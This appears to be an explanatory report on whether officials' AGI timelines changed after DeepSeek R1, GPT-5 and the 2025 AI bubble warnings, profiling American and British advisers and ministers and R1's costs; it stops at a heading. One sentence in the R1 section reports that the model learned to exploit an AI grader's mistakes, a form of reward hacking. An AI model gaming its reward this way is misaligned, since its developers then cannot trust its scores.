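# How officials' expectations of AGI changed after DeepSeek and GPT-5

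## AGI forecasts and the three events of 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task that a human can do. People differ on how capable such a system must be. Some mean a machine that could replace a typical office worker, others one that could match a leading scientist. Some prefer the term "transformative AI", which refers to the size of AI's effect on society rather than the range of its abilities. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Someone may expect AGI within a few years and superintelligence much later or never, so two forecasts can be compared only when both concern the same kind of system.

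In this field, a timeline is a stated expectation of when AGI will arrive. It can be a date ("by 2030"), a range, or a probability ("a 50% chance before 2032"). A remark that AGI is "not imminent" barely qualifies because it doesn't commit the speaker to a date.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2025 is an ordinary one by the end of 2026. A fast takeoff is a scenario in which AI improves itself so quickly that one developer leaves all others far behind. In the usual version, a company's AI becomes good enough at AI research to help build a better successor, which builds the next one faster still, and a rival who began only a few months behind never catches up. This is a claim about how fast events move once AI can do such research, and it does not specify when that will be. A person can expect AGI in 2028 and still think that several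 companies will reach it at about the same time.

### Why an official's timeline matters

Officials' AGI timelines affect which policies look urgent to them. One example is export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. In January 2025 Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the controls had so far reduced China's capacity to train AI models by only 10% to 15%. *How the U.S. could (and should) respond to DeepSeek* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Bresnick thought the controls might need another year or two to have a substantial effect, with the gap growing as American companies installed more of the latest chips. An official who expects AGI in 2027 has to consider whether that is soon enough, while one who expects it in 2045 may worry that China will have ample time to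 build its own chip industry.

Expectations about where AI was heading partly shaped the controls. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small team in Joe Biden's White House that acted early on the controls, and connects that work with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power.

Safety rules raise the same problem of timing. A law can take years to get from consultation to enforcement. In the autumn of 2025, Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI* described Britain's planned AI bill, which had not yet reached parliament, as repeatedly delayed. Delay does little harm if dangerous systems are twenty years off, and it lets lawmakers see what they are regulating, but it does a great deal of harm if the systems arrive before the bill does. Preparations for job loss, such as retraining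 schemes and changes to unemployment insurance, are also slow to build, and a minister who thinks AGI is decades away can reasonably leave them to a successor.

Expecting AGI by a certain date does not settle which policy to adopt. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* notes that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asks what that would involve. Critics argue that the expectation itself does damage. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects that existing AI already has on their citizens. It says the Biden and Trump administrations both acted as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies, putting investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction at their disposal.

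That criticism is relevant to how we read any official's forecast. A short timeline supports the case for export controls or public money for data centres, while a long one equally supports the case for selling chips abroad or holding off regulation. A forecast that suits an official's preferred policy may still be correct, but the match is a reason to look closely at why the official's forecast changed.

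### Three events

**DeepSeek R1, January 2025.** DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that R1 matched or beat o1, OpenAI's comparable model, on several standard tests. According to McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, DeepSeek said development cost under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of o1's reported cost. DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run of the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek's free app overtook ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store.

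On Monday 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the biggest drop ever for a US company. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. McKenna reported that two power companies had also fallen by mid-afternoon, Constellation Energy by 20% and Vistra by more than a quarter. These losses make sense if investors had decided that good models might need fewer chips and less electricity than they had assumed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's model "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, a comparison about how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Neither the cost of a model nor the size of the American lead is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

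**GPT-5, August 2025.** OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and expectations were high. Users first complained that it was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back as an option within days. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at a dinner the following week that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout". The other complaint was that GPT-5 was a smaller step forward than people had been led to expect. This complaint entered the argument over AGI timelines, whereas the model's tone is very little evidence of how close AGI is. Altman also told the reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them, so GPT-5 was an imperfect guide to what the company could build.

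**The bubble warnings, autumn 2025.** A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what future profits can justify. Altman raised the subject at the same dinner. He agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but also called AI the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Fortune (2025) reported that his remarks triggered a sell-off in technology shares. By early October, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos was speaking of a kind of "industrial bubble", though he expected the investments to prove worthwhile.

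Then the public institutions joined in. On 8 October the Bank of England published the view of its Financial Policy Committee, the body that watches for threats to the British financial system. Share prices looked stretched, the committee judged, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) sets out the grounds:

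- Measured against companies' average earnings over the past decade, American share prices were near their highest in 25 years, comparable to the peak of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that collapsed in 2000.
- Measured against forecast earnings they were also high, at 25 times the coming year's profits for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, but still below dot-com levels.
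- The five largest companies made up close to 30% of that index, more than at any point in 50 years.

The committee said prices could fall if progress in AI's capabilities or adoption was disappointing. It said they could also fall if conceptual breakthroughs changed how much infrastructure powerful models need.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) followed on 14 October, warning in its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) that valuations were stretched and markets appeared complacent. The same day, it raised its forecast for American growth while noting "echoes" of the late-1990s boom, as Rugaber (2025) reported in *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’*. The Bank of England repeated its warning on 2 December, describing American share valuations as close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, according to Commons (2025) in *DM BRIEF*.

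### The officials

An official here is someone who holds public office or a government advisory post when speaking. Someone who has left is a former official, a distinction that matters because former officials no longer have a government's policy to defend. Most of the statements below come from seven people.

| Speaker | Post | Dates | In post during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI (Biden) | June 2023 to January 2025 | None of the market events |
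| David Sacks | White House special adviser for AI and crypto (Trump) | Named December 2024, left March 2026 | All three |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI (Trump) | Named December 2024, left June 2026 | All three |
| JD Vance | US vice president | From 20 January 2025 | All three |
| Peter Kyle | UK technology secretary | 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025 | DeepSeek, GPT-5 |
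| Liz Kendall | UK technology secretary | 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 | Bubble warnings |
| Kanishka Narayan | UK junior technology minister, then minister for AI | 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026, then from 20 July 2026 | Bubble warnings |

Buchanan is an academic who has written three books on AI, cybersecurity and national security and coordinated the Biden administration's actions on AI, according to Harvard's *Ben Buchanan*. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) gives the dates of his advisory post. He had left government by the time of the January sell-off, so he was a former official when he made his best-known forecast, that transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade.

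Donald Trump named Sacks, a venture capitalist, to the new role of "AI and crypto czar" on 5 December 2024. Fortune (2024) described him as a prominent Silicon Valley fundraiser for Trump and a close associate of Vance, who was also an investor before he became a senator for Ohio. In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2025) noted that the White House had waived ethics restrictions so that Sacks could keep investments in AI and crypto companies, and asked whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit on his temporary post. He did not serve those days consecutively. When his term ended in March 2026, he became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. That is an advisory post, so Sacks still counts as an official after that date.

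Sacks recruited Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which aimed to build data centres and energy supply, keep American companies' models in the lead and spread American AI technology abroad. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Krishnan left in June 2026 but that Sacks expected him to continue as an "outside adviser". The profile is hostile, and the group behind it campaigns against corporate influence in government.

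Britain's technology ministers changed halfway through this period. The government biographies *The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP*, *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP* and *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* show that Kyle moved to the business department four weeks after the GPT-5 launch and that Kendall arrived from the department for work and pensions. In Transformer's view, Kendall was less interested in AI than in other topics, which left room for Narayan, a former technology investor who already knew the arguments about catastrophic risk when he took the job. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, scrapped the technology department and had Narayan attend cabinet, the first AI minister to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*).

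These dates limit what a comparison can show. No British technology minister was in post for all three events, so any change in the British line on AGI between January and December 2025 may only reflect a change of minister. The same goes for any contrast between Buchanan and Sacks, who served different presidents. Sacks, Krishnan and Vance are better subjects, since each held office from the first event to the last and can be compared with his own earlier statements. But all three had policies to promote, and their public statements may not match what they privately believed.

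Did officials change their AGI forecasts during 2025? If so, was it because of what the three events showed, because AI developers had begun to talk differently, or because a new forecast suited the policies officials already favoured?

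## What counts as a revised expectation

A revised expectation here means a change in one speaker's stated timeline for the same kind of system between two dated statements. For example, if an adviser says in March 2025 that AGI will probably arrive by 2028, and in October says 2032 for the same kind of system, the adviser has revised the forecast by four years. Going from a 50% chance by 2030 to a 20% chance by 2030 is also a revision. We can't compare two statements if either lacks a date or a probability.

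Officials rarely give a precise date. Most say something like "in the next few years", so the date of the remark matters as much as its wording. "Within two years" meant 2027 when said in March 2025 and 2028 when said in March 2026, so a speaker who repeats the phrase a year later has pushed the forecast back by a year.

The probability of AGI by a fixed date can also change without any news. Someone might give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within five years and think the chance is the same, about 13%, in each year that begins without it. If a year passes without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the remaining four years is 1 − 0.5^(4/5), or about 43%. The drop from 50% to 43% is a revision, but the passage of time fully explains it, whereas a drop to 10% would need another explanation.

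### Changes that resemble a revision

A difference between two officials' views doesn't show that either one changed his mind. In March 2025, Ben Buchanan expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years. In August, David Sacks dismissed predictions of a sudden takeoff, as Fortune (2025) reported. Readers can easily mistake this change of personnel for officials lowering their expectations of AGI, because headlines treat "the White House" as a single speaker.

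The word AGI causes a similar problem because it can mean different things. A minister might predict AGI in three years, meaning AI that can do an office worker's job, and later say fifteen, meaning AI that can do a leading scientist's job. The minister could have held both views all along. If a speaker didn't define AGI, we often can't tell whether their expectation changed.

Sometimes only an official's emphasis changes. At a White House briefing on 13 January 2025, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, about the greatest threat facing the next administration. He chose AI over China and Russia and spoke of the "breathtaking speed" with which it would transform the world, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Five days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his warning that the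 next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. By the summer he was calling his own way of thinking about AI "kind of boring" and wanted to work on cyber attacks and job losses before questions about superintelligence. His tone had become much less urgent, but neither January remark put a date on AGI, so he had no forecast to revise.

Estimates of America's lead over China are separate from estimates of when AGI will arrive. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, presented the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI at the National Defense University on 24 October. He warned that unless the government put AI to use faster, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead", as FedScoop reported. An official might decide that the lead has shrunk from a year to three months, which would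 change the expected gap between America and China reaching AGI but wouldn't tell us when either will reach it.

Speakers can also grow more confident in something they have believed for years. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that hypotheses he had brought to the White House in 2021, about AI's importance for national security and the central role of computing power, had since come true. He said he could not have proved them at the time. He had already argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that America should focus on computing power rather than data. More confidence is arguably a change in probability, which would make it a revision if it concerned AGI's arrival date, but Buchanan's concerned what drives AI progress.

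A date can also be mistaken for a forecast when it is a goal. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and reaches superintelligence within a few years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the group later moved its dates back. This was a revised expectation, since the same forecasters gave a later date for the same kind of system. In July 2026 the group proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That proposal doesn't show that the group's forecast changed, because a person can campaign for 2040 and still expect superintelligence by 2030 if the campaign fails.

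### Buchanan's forecast of March 2025

The clearest American timeline from the months before GPT-5 came from Buchanan, a former official, on the New York Times podcast *The Ezra Klein Show* on 4 March 2025. He doubted that AI would quite meet what he called the canonical definition of AGI, which covers almost any cognitive task, in the next four years or so. But he expected extraordinarily capable systems within a couple of years, probably during Donald Trump's presidency.

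He made separate forecasts about two kinds of system. He expected AI to be extraordinarily capable by about 2027, and probably by January 2029, when Trump's term ends, but "extraordinarily capable" is too vague to check. He also thought that AGI in the full sense would probably not arrive by about March 2029. AGI in this sense is well defined, but he did not say whether he expected it in 2030 or 2045.

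This limits which later statements could count as revisions. If Buchanan had said in the autumn that full AGI would probably arrive by 2028, he would have brought his forecast forward, but a date of 2035 would not have contradicted what he said in the interview. His end-of-decade forecast for transformative AI is also consistent with the interview, since anyone who expects such systems by January 2029 also expects them by 2030.

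The Times called the episode "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", which is stronger than what Buchanan said. As a former official, he could not speak for the administration then in office. He also spoke of what he expected rather than what he knew, and the systems he expected soon might fall a little short of AGI. The title does have some basis in Klein's remark that people in AI laboratories and government had been telling him for months that AGI was coming fast. The shortfall would also hardly matter for many purposes. For example, a system that could do most office work but not quite all of it would still be an emergency for a labour ministry.

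But it matters a great deal for tracking revisions, because later coverage followed the title. The Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* reported that Buchanan thought systems able to handle virtually any cognitive task might be only a few years away, and likely in Trump's second term. It left out his doubt about the full definition. Anyone who started from that article would mistake Buchanan's next repetition of his caveat for a revision, although he had held the same view throughout.

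In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus accepted Buchanan's definition of AGI as reasonable and put the chance of reaching it in the next two to three years at almost zero. He was disputing the short timeline that Klein had built his episode around, and he cited GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released a few days before the episode, as a disappointment. Marcus and Buchanan both doubted that AGI in the full sense would come so soon, but they differed over how much doubt was justified and what would come first. Sorting people by whether they believe AGI is near therefore tells us little about what they expect.

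Buchanan gave the interview five weeks after the January sell-off in technology shares, so he had had time to take DeepSeek into account, and he still expected very powerful AI soon. It is harder to establish whether his timeline changed, because no dated AGI forecast that he made in office is known. He told Klein that the Biden team had been building a foundation for something that would not arrive during its time in office, but this recollection rules out only a forecast of AGI before January 2025. He may have moved his dates by a year in either direction after R1 without saying so publicly.

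His later remarks leave it unclear whether his AGI timeline had changed since March. Speaking to ChinaTalk in late 2025, after GPT-5, he saw no signs of AI progress slowing down and thought it was, if anything, accelerating. His main example was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a faster way to multiply matrices, an operation central to AI training. He took this as the best evidence so far of AI helping to build its own successors. But he was also bullish about the pace of progress in March, when he may already have expected it to speed up, and he gave ChinaTalk no new date for AGI.

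### Sullivan's planning assumption

Sullivan came closest to giving a date in a summer 2025 interview, when he was a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School (The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*). 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin’s AI Policy approach* dates the interview to August, but the interviewer, Nathan Labenz, said it took place about a week after the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in late July. Sullivan was therefore probably speaking just before GPT-5 launched.

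Labenz asked Sullivan how soon he expected powerful AI. Sullivan replied that it might come in the next couple of years, and that governments had to make policy on the basis that this was "a distinct possibility". He did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030. He had heard from very capable people that it was coming fast, and from equally capable people that several things had to happen first and could take a long time.

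This is a planning assumption, not a forecast. A government can prepare for a flood that it thinks has only a one-in-twenty chance of happening. Sullivan's answer is compatible with either a 10% or a 70% chance of powerful AI by 2030, so he could have privately moved from one to the other without changing what he said. His approach is a reasonable response to disagreement among experts, but it gives us no earlier timeline to compare with a later one.

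He also said that he had taken the possibility very seriously while in office. We have no strong reason to doubt him, and his January warnings are consistent with that. But people's memories of their own forecasts tend to shift towards what they believe now, so an August account of what someone thought in January cannot substitute for a remark made in January.

We can't infer Sullivan's timeline from the policies he preferred. He wanted to deal with concrete problems first, such as AI-assisted hacking and the need for better social insurance for people who lose their jobs. Labenz suggested that this made sense only if there was time. Sullivan disagreed. He had read *AI 2027*, sent it to many people and called some of them to ask how right it was. He argued that even if the world was heading that way, practical work on near-term risks would build the policy tools that an extreme scenario would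 require. One can doubt this, since unemployment insurance would not do much about a runaway AI in 2027. But his answer shows that someone can favor the same policy with a short timeline or a long one.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the chip controls did not depend on any assumption about AGI, and that officials justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. Biden officials could therefore defend their main AI policy without a dated forecast, which may be one reason they left so few.

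### Vance, Sacks and Krishnan before August 2025

In an interview dated 21 May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked JD Vance how likely it was that AI would bring a profound economic revolution while Trump and Vance were in office. Vance gives no probability in the machine transcript, Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*. He said that people in the 1970s predicted cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but that there are more tellers today, doing somewhat different jobs. He hoped for something similar with truck drivers, who might leave the long motorway stretches to AI and concentrate on the last miles of a delivery. Douthat remarked that this implied a relatively slow pace of change compared with other people's predictions, and Vance accepted the description.

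That was a view about jobs. AGI could arrive in 2028 and take fifteen years to spread through the economy, slowed by regulation, habit and the cost of replacing equipment. Vance's answer would be right in that case, and also if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Elsewhere in the interview he sounded much less relaxed, saying we could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity or safe bank accounts. Neither passage contains a forecast of AGI, though a writer could quote his remarks on truck drivers to suggest that he had a long timeline in May, or those on bank accounts to suggest a short one.

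Vance also mentioned that he had read *AI 2027*, the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat (2025) had interviewed about it the week before in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, noted this in *AI #117* and thought Vance was considering the subject "for real". Marcus, more pessimistically, thought the White House in general was taking its cues from podcasts that had accepted *AI 2027* uncritically. Vance's answers don't fit his view well. Vance seems to have taken the scenario seriously without adopting its dates, since he still expected work to change rather slowly. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on.

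The evidence on Sacks is thinner. Before Trump appointed him, he reportedly posted, and later deleted, remarks about OpenAI's declared mission to create AGI. According to *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024), he found "something unsettling" in the mission. He thought it was useful if it motivated staff to make good products, but concerning to the extent that it might succeed. So he treated AGI as possible and worrying, but he did not say when it might come. Deleting the posts, if he did, was not a revision either, because it did not replace them with another forecast.

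Neither Sacks nor Sriram Krishnan is known to have made a dated forecast of AGI before August 2025. When both men posted that month that AGI was not close, they may have changed their minds, or they may have thought so all along and seen a good moment to say it. Their posts dismissed other people's short timelines, which doesn't show that they had given up short timelines of their own. Without an earlier forecast for comparison, nobody can show whether their views changed or stayed the same.

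Elon Musk made the boldest prediction of anyone close to the new administration. Goldman noted that earlier in 2024 he had said AI could surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025. Trump later chose him to head the Department of Government Efficiency. Musk gave a date, but "could" makes his prediction hard to prove wrong, and he made it as the owner of an AI company, not as an official.

### When speakers change jobs

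DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office, when almost everyone who had spoken for the White House on AI left. Any difference between the government's positions before and after the release could therefore just as well come from the election. If R1 had appeared in October 2024, Buchanan and Sullivan would have had three months to respond as officials, and we could have compared their responses with their earlier remarks.

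Policy documents don't reliably show whether officials' expectations have changed. Sullivan pointed out that the Trump administration had not discarded the Biden memorandum of October 2024, but a new team can keep its predecessors' policy without sharing their expectations. A surviving document is therefore weak evidence that officials' timelines stayed the same, just as a cancelled one is weak evidence that they changed.

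We can follow individuals across the change of office. Under the definition, Buchanan remains the same speaker whether he is in the White House or at a university, so a new date from him would be a revision, but not a change in the government's view. The same applies to Krishnan, who left the White House in June 2026. If he had forecast in May that AGI would arrive by 2035, and in July that it would arrive by 2029, he would have revised his forecast, but only the May forecast would have been an official's.

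Former officials who go to work with AI companies are harder to judge. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he does some advising for Anthropic and for other AI and cybersecurity companies. Marcus argues that predictions of imminent AGI help such companies raise money. If so, an adviser's short timeline may suit the client. Buchanan's later statements should still count, because a new date for the same kind of system would be a revised forecast whatever the cause. His advisory work might bear on why he changed it, as might anything he had learned about the technology from the inside. Sacks moved from industry into government. His venture capital firm had invested in Musk's company xAI before he joined the government, so his earlier posts about OpenAI concerned a competitor of xAI.

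The table gives the American statements from before the launch of GPT-5.

| Speaker | Earlier statement | Date | Contains a timeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI could surpass human intelligence by the end of 2025 | 2024, before taking office | Yes, though hedged |
| David Sacks | OpenAI's AGI mission is a concern if it might succeed | Before December 2024 | No |
| Jake Sullivan | The next few years will decide whether AI leads to catastrophe | 18 January 2025 | No |
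| Ben Buchanan | Extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years; full AGI doubtful within four | 4 March 2025, after leaving office | Yes |
| JD Vance | AI will change work at a relatively slow pace | 21 May 2025 | No |
| Jake Sullivan | Powerful AI is possible within a couple of years but not certain by 2030 | Summer 2025, after leaving office | No, a planning assumption |
| Sriram Krishnan | None found | None | No |

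## What officials concluded from the DeepSeek release

The Trump administration was a week old when DeepSeek's R1 shook the stock market, and its officials had to respond within a day or two. They talked mostly about America's lead over China. People could also use R1 to argue for either an earlier or a later arrival of AGI.

### What DeepSeek built, and for how much

R1 is an open-weight model. DeepSeek released its weights, the numbers a model learns during training, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell them, but did not release the training data. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepSeek explain that they started with V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for solving mathematics, programming and science problems whose answers a computer could check. An early version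 called R1-Zero learned this way without first imitating worked solutions. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

The finished R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competition programming but was behind it in some other subjects. DeepSeek's researchers took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because they had trouble accessing the model from mainland China.

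| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

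DeepSeek gave the cost of V3 in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the cost of turning V3 into R1 in a later version of the R1 paper. Both figures are based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples to train R1 on | 5,000 | $10,000 |
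| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

People often mixed up the figures for V3 and R1. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) gave V3's cost and release date as R1's. When R1's cost of $294,000 came out in September, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explained that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for V3. The total was still well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost.

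The V3 cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek pointed out. It is also calculated as if the chips were rented. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H800. He estimated that they cost around $1 billion but could not confirm the reports. If they are correct, the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3 were about 4% of its stock.

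Other developers have described where the rest of the computing goes. In *Olmo 3* (2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI calculated that training their own model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. They preferred to report how long the work took because they thought a single dollar figure didn't reflect the resources required. In one stage, they ran four versions of the same training on 256 chips each for 36 hours to find the best setting.

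V3's reported cost is believable for a model of its size. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate that V3 took about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The estimate supports the reported amount of computing but doesn't show how good the model was for the money.

By the sell-off of 27 January, DeepSeek had matched o1 and its app had become popular. Investors were not reacting to a new price, since DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier. Nvidia's loss that day was more than double the previous one-day record, its own from the previous September, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. Fortune's *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks* (2025) reported that Broadcom, another chip company, fell more than 19% and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's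 chips, more than 15%. American shares as a whole lost over $1 trillion.

### How much of America's lead was left?

Officials most commonly concluded that America's lead had shrunk. Amy Zegart, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a podcast (Hoover Institution, 2025) that people in Washington had thought the United States was "really far ahead" in large language models. DeepSeek's R1 then roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had introduced in September 2024, so a Chinese company seemed to be about four months behind.

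That number depends on which models one compares. DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 from 17 December, five weeks before R1, but Amodei judged V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Release dates are also a rough guide, because a company may finish a model long before releasing it.

Amodei gave another reason not to overestimate R1's importance. Companies had only just begun using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, so raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still produced huge gains, and several companies could build good reasoning models at the same time. He expected this to end once the leading companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this training, when a shortage of chips would hold Chinese companies back.

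A follower also has an easier job than a leader. Zegart noted that DeepSeek knew a model like o1 was possible before it set out to build one. David Sacks told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had also used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that depends on distillation can stay close behind the leader but will struggle to overtake it. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that V3's web data included some AI-generated text. According to Scientific American, Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, could not be completely sure there had been no copying, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without it.

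Other evidence suggested that DeepSeek would stay close to American labs. Zegart's team traced 201 of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never trained outside China. Chip restrictions don't limit the supply of researchers trained in China.

Some analysts doubted that the lead in building the best model was the most important one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in GZERO Media's *Is DeepSeek the next US national security threat* that America was obsessed with building the most powerful model, perhaps even AGI, while China might win the race to supply cheap and useful ones. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* described the release as alarming but not a turning point in the competition. Chinese policymakers and defence analysts, however, saw it as a change in the balance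 of power, according to Defense One (2025).

R1 was good evidence that Washington had overestimated the lead, but weak evidence about whether the gap would go on closing.

### Would cheaper training bring AGI sooner or later?

The case for expecting AGI sooner is that, under the scaling laws, a more efficient method has the same effect as more chips. If developers keep their budgets and use the savings to train better models, they will reach any given level of ability, including AGI, earlier. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday* reproduces a post in which Stephen McAleer, a researcher at OpenAI, makes this argument by asking readers to imagine what reasoning models could do with a large amount of computing, given how well they did with a small amount.

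If AGI needs a fixed amount of training at today's efficiency, and efficiency normally improves fourfold each year, which was Amodei's guess, then an extra gain of a factor *m* brings AGI forward by log *m* / log 4 years, provided forecasters had not already expected it. A doubling brings it forward by six months, because efficiency normally doubles in that time. If developers also triple their spending every year, their effective computing power grows twelvefold, and the same doubling brings AGI forward by only a little over three months.

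Even a real surprise about cost would therefore justify only a modest change in the expected date of AGI. R1-Zero may have been more important than the cost. It learned to reason only from whether its answers were right or wrong, without examples to copy, so the method isn't limited by the supply of human-written examples. One reader of Amodei's essay, commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether the large laboratories already knew this would work or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. If they knew, they learned little about timelines from R1-Zero, but the result would still have been news to most people outside the laboratories.

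The method has a limit that matters for AGI. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* that it depends on reliable rewards, which are hard to design for tasks such as writing. When they used another AI model to grade answers, R1 could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. They expected systems trained this way to surpass people at any task a computer can mark, but much of the work people do can't be marked this way.

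The fall in training costs could also be a reason to expect AGI later. Most short timelines assume that companies will spend enormous sums on computing. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors were selling because they thought a "fast follower" could capture much of the benefit. If a competitor can copy a leading model for a small fraction of the cost, the leader may never earn its money back. Investors would then stop paying for the largest data centres, and forecasts that relied on them would be too early. Trager did not endorse this argument, and said that nobody really knew whether being at the frontier was worth the extra money.

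ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* applied similar reasoning to a forecast. Amodei had projected in 2024 that building a new model could eventually cost $100 billion or more, and the article suggested that R1's $294,000 had "completely shot down" this projection. But the $294,000 covered only the last stage of training a model that matched an existing one, while Amodei's figure was for the whole cost of a much more capable future model.

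DeepSeek itself also showed little sign of thinking chips had become less important. A guest on ChinaTalk pointed out that its chief executive had said the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek had become efficient because it had to, and would still have liked more chips. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* likewise called it misleading to conclude that computing power now mattered less.

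Still, the worry about investment remains even if more chips make better models, because the chips could fail to make a profit and the money would then run out. A commenter on Amodei's essay asked why investors expected Nvidia to sell so many chips if near-frontier models cost $10 million to $100 million to train. Part of the reason is that developers use most of their chips for research and for running models for customers, so the cost of one training run is a poor guide to total demand.

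AGI would come sooner if developers spent their savings on better models, and later if investors cut developers' budgets. In January 2025, an official could have defended moving the expected date in either direction. By autumn, critics were complaining that companies were investing too much in AI, which counts against the idea that DeepSeek would frighten them into spending less.

### Amodei's reading of R1

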